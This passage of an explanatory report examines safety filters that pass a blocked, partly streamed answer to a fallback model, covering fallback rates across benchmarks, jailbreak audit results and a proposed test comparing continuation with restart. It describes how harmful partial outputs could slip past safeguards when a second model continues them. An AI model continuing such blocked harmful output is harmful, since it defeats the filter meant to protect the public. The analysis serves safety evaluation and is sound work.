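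Anthropic also notes that these audits use jailbreaks mainly to look for misuse by users and do not yet examine subtle changes in a model's alignment afterwards. If a second model takes over and stays in place for the rest of a conversation, such changes might appear several turns later, and the audits would miss them.

The software blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* about another result in the Fable 5.1 card, that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how many attacks reached each model. If 900 of 1,000 attacks reached the fallback model, 100 stayed with the first model, and each attack had a 1% chance of success on either, nine successes on the fallback model would be typical, and there would be a 37% chance of none on the first. A weak fallback model could also produce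 this pattern without any influence from a partial output.

The balance between a model's own refusals and its filters can change with each release. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the safeguards it uses in production. The model helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A first model that refuses less will begin more harmful answers, so more of the partial answers left when its filter stops it may be dangerous. Because Opus 5.5 has fallback models, tests of the whole system matter more than tests of Opus 5.5 alone.

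Fable 5.2, released in November, again relies on strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Results for Fable 5 and 5.1 may not apply to it, because a new first model writes different partial outputs even if the second model stays the same.

### How often fallback happens

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, so more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. Other figures vary widely with the kind of work:

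| Use of Fable 5 | How often it fell back |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis's benchmarks | 2% |
| Terminal-Bench | 20.9% of trials |
| Vending-Bench | Never |
| Anthropic's misuse audit | Over half of transcripts |

Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, reports the 2% figure from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, but warns that Anthropic's figure measures something different. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, takes the Terminal-Bench figure from Anthropic's system card. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to complete by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic says that no part of the testing company Andon Labs' evaluation on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which agents run vending machines, triggered a fallback.

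A measured block rate depends on the unit counted as well as the tasks tested. Anthropic's figure counts sessions, so a session with one block among 40 requests counts as blocked, although only 2.5% of its requests were. An average across all users also hides large differences between them. Someone who writes letters may never see a fallback, while a biologist or security engineer may see one every day.

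On Terminal-Bench, the agents fell back partway through a task, so Opus 4.8 took over work that Fable 5 had begun. These cases resemble the agent takeovers in other experiments, except that a real safety filter triggered the switch. Because the tasks were harmless, the results can show how much a switch lowers performance but not whether the second model completes something dangerous. For Fable 5.1, paddo puts the drop at 5.1 percentage points compared with Mythos 5.1, and attributes it to cybersecurity safeguards reacting to unrelated tasks.

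The June figures are also out of date because Anthropic updated its biology classifier in August and has changed the safeguards with each new model.

None of these rates gives the number of harmful continuations. Suppose, using invented figures, that a service has a million sessions and 5% of them contain one block. If a tenth of the blocks come midway through an answer, and one in 100 of those concerns a truly harmful request, the second model receives 50 harmful partial outputs. A lower rate of fallback would reduce that total without making any individual case safer. A company could easily count the share of blocks that come midway, which would narrow the estimate considerably.

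### The missing comparison

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that people can misuse combinations of models that are each safe on their own. Neither their work nor the later studies of shared reasoning, agent takeovers and whole systems isolates the effect of continuing a blocked answer. Isolating that effect would require giving the same blocked answers to the same second model in two ways.

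Such a test could proceed as follows:

1. Collect answers that a real filter stopped midway, with the full conversation and the partial output. Have experts sort them into harmful and harmless requests.
2. Send each request to the second model several times as a restart and several times as a continuation, keeping the system instructions and other settings the same.
3. Record refusals, and have graders judge everything the user would end up with.
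4. Repeat the grading after applying the second model's filter, to see which answers would actually reach a user.

In a streamed service, the reader has already seen the partial output under either arrangement. Let z be the partial output, y_C the continuation and y_R the restarted answer, and let S be a score for how much a text helps someone do harm. The extra harm from continuing is then

S(z and y_C) − S(z and y_R)

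Grading y_R alone would make the restart look safer than it is, because the user could combine y_R with the fragment. Grading y_R alone would be correct only if the service had withheld the fragment from the user.

Graders should also score the partial output, z, by itself. A high score would mean that the filter acted too late, whatever the second model did next. The difference between S(z and y_C) and S(z) would show how much the second model's continuation, y_C, added, and the difference in refusal rates would show whether the partial output weakened the second model's refusal. These measurements could separate risks that an average misuse score combines.

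The test should also include harmless requests, to measure how many wrongful refusals continuation prevents. Preventing them is the main safety-related argument for continuation. It would also help to shorten some partial outputs before the second model receives them. If removing the last 100 tokens made continuation nearly as safe as a restart, a service could keep most of the convenience of continuation.

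Smaller effects take more cases to detect. About a dozen harmful cases, each sent both ways, would usually be enough to detect a difference between 10% and 60%, as in the earlier invented example. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 680 harmful cases, by the usual standard of an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the 5% significance level. If only one midway block in ten were harmful, reviewers would have to sort through about 6,800 blocks to find that many. Comparing the two results for each request would somewhat reduce the number of cases needed.

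An ordinary developer could run part of this test on harmless requests, since Anthropic's rules often allow either kind of retry after a false alarm in a streamed answer. Testing dangerous requests is harder because it requires real examples, expert graders and a secure place to keep the answers. The company that runs the filter already has the blocked answers and controls both models, so it is best placed to run the test or let outside evaluators run it.
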